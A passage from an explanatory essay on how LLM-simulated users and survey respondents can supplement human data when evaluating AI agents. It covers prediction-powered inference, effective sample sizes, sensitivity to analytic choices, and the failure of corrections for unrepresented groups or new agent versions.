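Here $\bar{h}_n$ and $\bar{s}_n$ are the human and simulated averages over the human-tested tasks, and $\bar{s}_N$ is the simulated average over the large set. With $\lambda=1$ this is the plain correction, and with $\lambda=0$ it ignores the simulator. The best weight with unlimited simulation is $\rho\sigma_h/\sigma_s$, which reduces the variance to $(1-\rho^2)\sigma_h^2/n$. The number of human-tested tasks needed for a given precision therefore falls by the square of the correlation:

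| Correlation | Human sample needed, plain correction | Human sample needed, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% more | 9% less |
| 0.5 | No change | 25% less |
| 0.7 | 40% less | 49% less |
| 0.9 | 80% less | 81% less |

In the earlier calculation, detecting a real 4-point gap took about 2,300 human conversations per agent. A correlation of 0.7 between simulated and human results would cut that to about 1,200. The saving is smaller with fewer simulated conversations, and it halves if simulated users cover only as many additional tasks as people did.

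Luck in the human results limits the correlation even for a perfect simulator. Suppose the true difference between two agents' chances of success has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, and the luck of a single attempt raises the standard deviation of the observed human difference to 60 points. A simulator that predicted every true chance exactly would still have a correlation of only 30/60 = 0.5 with those results, and would reduce the human sample needed by 25%.

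### Savings found so far

Studies usually report the saving as a gain in effective sample size, the number of people needed for the same precision without a simulator. Published gains are modest. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 predicted decisions on moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data was at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions.

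Krsteski and colleagues estimated the average answer to three survey questions, about food intake, living standards and the Supreme Court. They simulated respondents in four ways and used 100 human answers to correct each estimate. Without correction, the four methods were off by 35% to 86% on average. In all 12 combinations of question and method, the plain correction was less precise than the 100 human answers alone, reducing the effective sample size by 14% to 73%. The tuned weight increased the effective sample size in all 12, but only by 1% to 14%. The average weights were between 0.05 and 0.3, so the final estimates relied mostly on the human answers.

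Krsteski and colleagues describe the 7% to 19% average error left after the plain correction as remaining bias. I suspect most of it is random variation, because they averaged the absolute distance from the true answer, and an unbiased but noisy estimate would also show an error on that measure.

Language models also did worse than ordinary statistical models when there was enough data to train the statistical models. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested both on 83 outcomes from two large US surveys, with over three million census records as the large pool in each case. Statistical models trained on survey answers raised the effective sample size by 7% to 12% on average, compared with under 3% for the best language models. The gains were mostly smaller for differences between demographic groups than for averages, which suggests that they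 may also be smaller for comparisons between systems.

Language models were more competitive on questions with few previous answers. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers.

We would expect these small gains because, as described earlier, simulators predict individual differences only weakly. Ahn and colleagues found squared correlations of 1.8% to 10.8%. With the best weight on its predictions, a simulator would reduce the number of participants needed by the same percentages.

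None of these studies compared two agents, so it is unknown how many human participants the method would save in such a comparison. Kantharuban and Mueller's results are discouraging, since their simulated customers were barely better than chance at reproducing which individual conversations succeeded. Having several people attempt each task would raise the correlation between simulated and human results, but it would also require more people, which the method is meant to avoid.

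### How many people a simulator is worth

A simulator's accuracy can also be expressed as a number of people. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, define a simulator as worth $r$ respondents if its average squared error equals that of $r$ randomly chosen people. If $\theta_k$ is the true share of people choosing option $k$ and $c_k$ is the simulated share, then

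$$r=\frac{\text{average of }\sum_k\theta_k(1-\theta_k)}{\text{average of }\sum_k(c_k-\theta_k)^2}.$$

Sixteen simulators were each as informative as 6 to 23 human respondents on 961 older survey questions, and as 7 to 49 on 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training. If people split 60–40 on a question, a sample of 23 would typically be off by about 10 percentage points.

Researchers can combine a simulator's prediction with answers from $n$ real respondents by counting the prediction as $r$ extra people, which gives the combined estimate an effective sample size of $n+r$. This helps small surveys most: if $r$ is 23, the effective sample size rises from 50 to 73, but from 1,000 to only 1,023. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead increases the effective sample size by a percentage, so a 2.8% gain raises 50 to about 51 and 1,000 to 1,028.

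Pooling leaves in some of the simulator's bias, which PPI removes on each question, and relies on that bias being small on average. Looking only at the total can therefore obscure large errors on individual questions. For the best simulator, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the total squared error. The simulator's worth also fell to between 13 and 17 respondents on surveys covering Africa, Latin America and a range of other countries.

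Adding more simulators hardly helped, because they shared most of their errors. On the older questions, all 16 together were only as useful as 25 respondents, but would have been as useful as 207 if their errors had been unrelated. When the best simulator was off by more than 5 points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

Real answers to related questions were much more useful. On a set of weekly US polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents by itself, 39 when given the results of three other questions from the same poll, and 51 when given the results of half the poll. Its predictions for groups such as women or young voters were worth 27 members of the group, and 163 when the prompt included the overall result.

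The same idea applies to agents. Suppose a simulator's system-specific errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, as in an earlier example. Its error in comparing two agents then has a variance of 18, even with unlimited runs. A human study would have the same variance with about 260 conversations per agent, far fewer than the 2,300 needed to detect a 4-point gap.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, ask how many simulated answers a researcher can use before the result looks more certain than it is. They use earlier questions with known human answers to find the largest simulated sample whose confidence intervals still contain the human result often enough.

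By this measure, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on opinion questions, while none of the eight models was worth much more than 20 on school maths questions. Bang and colleagues found that a version of this formula gave about half as many respondents as their own formula on the older surveys, so the two sets of numbers are not interchangeable.

### How much the researcher's choices matter

Simulating people requires choosing a model, a prompt, a temperature and how much detail to give about each person. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much these choices matter. In the first study, Cummins simulated 85 real people's answers to two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings about Black and White Americans. Cummins tried 252 combinations of nine models, their temperature or reasoning settings,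 three levels of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions.

People's scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong relationship in either direction. The most accurate simulation used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. With everything else unchanged, the correlation was 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

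Some of this spread is due to chance, because 85 people is a small sample for estimating a correlation. If every combination had a true correlation of 0.21, the average Cummins found, chance alone would spread the results from roughly −0.1 to 0.5, but the observed range is much wider. The small sample also makes it hard to tell which combinations were accurate, since two random halves of the human data typically differed by 0.24.

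The second study repeated Argyle and colleagues' (2023) well-known simulation of US voters with 66 combinations of settings. The original had reproduced the relationships between survey answers well, with a correlation of 0.72 between the human and simulated patterns. Among the 53 combinations that gave enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

Picking the combination that best matches some human data is risky if the sample is small. Cummins chose the best one on half of the 85 people, where it gave a correlation of 0.169 against a human value of 0.165. On the other half, it gave −0.02 against a human value of 0.357. The same procedure worked much better in the second study, which had 500 people, and the match between patterns fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

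PPI doesn't remove this problem. Each corrected estimate is right on average if the researcher chooses the simulator in advance. But a company that tried 50 prompts and reported the one that put its own agent furthest ahead would exaggerate the lead, even if it corrected every estimate properly.

Cummins recommends that researchers register the purpose, the human benchmark and the measure of success before generating any data, and then report results for a range of reasonable settings. For a comparison of agents, I would also fix in advance the number of runs, the rule for choosing $\lambda$ and how to handle conversations in which the simulator refuses or breaks down. Cummins had to exclude 13 of the 66 combinations in the second study because of missing answers. Deciding on exclusions after seeing the results gives researchers another way to change those results.

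### Missing groups and new systems

A correction applies only to the kinds of people in the human sample it came from. In the retail study by Seshadri and colleagues, a company that recruited only speakers of Standard American English would have found almost nothing to correct, but would still have overestimated its agent's success with speakers of African American Vernacular English by about 11 points.

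A single correction for everyone can make estimates worse for some groups, even when the human sample includes all of them. When Krsteski and colleagues applied an overall correction to estimates of food intake, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. Separate corrections need enough people in each group, and Wei and Zhu warn that corrections for very small groups can be unstable.

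Simulated people can't be relied on to correct an unbalanced human sample. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes a test of prediction-powered inference (PPI) with human samples that contained too many conservatives, men or highly educated people, among other imbalances. Averaged over three experiments and 16 kinds of imbalance, PPI had a larger error than the human sample alone, whatever the sample size. The groups may have responded similarly to the experiments, which would have left little for PPI to correct.

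The correction also applies only to the systems that people tested. An 8-point correction to the difference between A and B can't be used for agent C, because talkative simulated customers may help C more or less than they help A or B.

Even a new version of A needs a new human test. Of the 18 points that simulation added to the old version's success rate, 8 came from simulated customers volunteering information that A should have requested. Suppose the new version asks for it. Its success rate with real customers rises from 60% to 68%, but its simulated rate stays at 78% because the simulated customers were already supplying the information. A developer who subtracted the old 18 points would get 60% and wrongly conclude that the update had made no difference.
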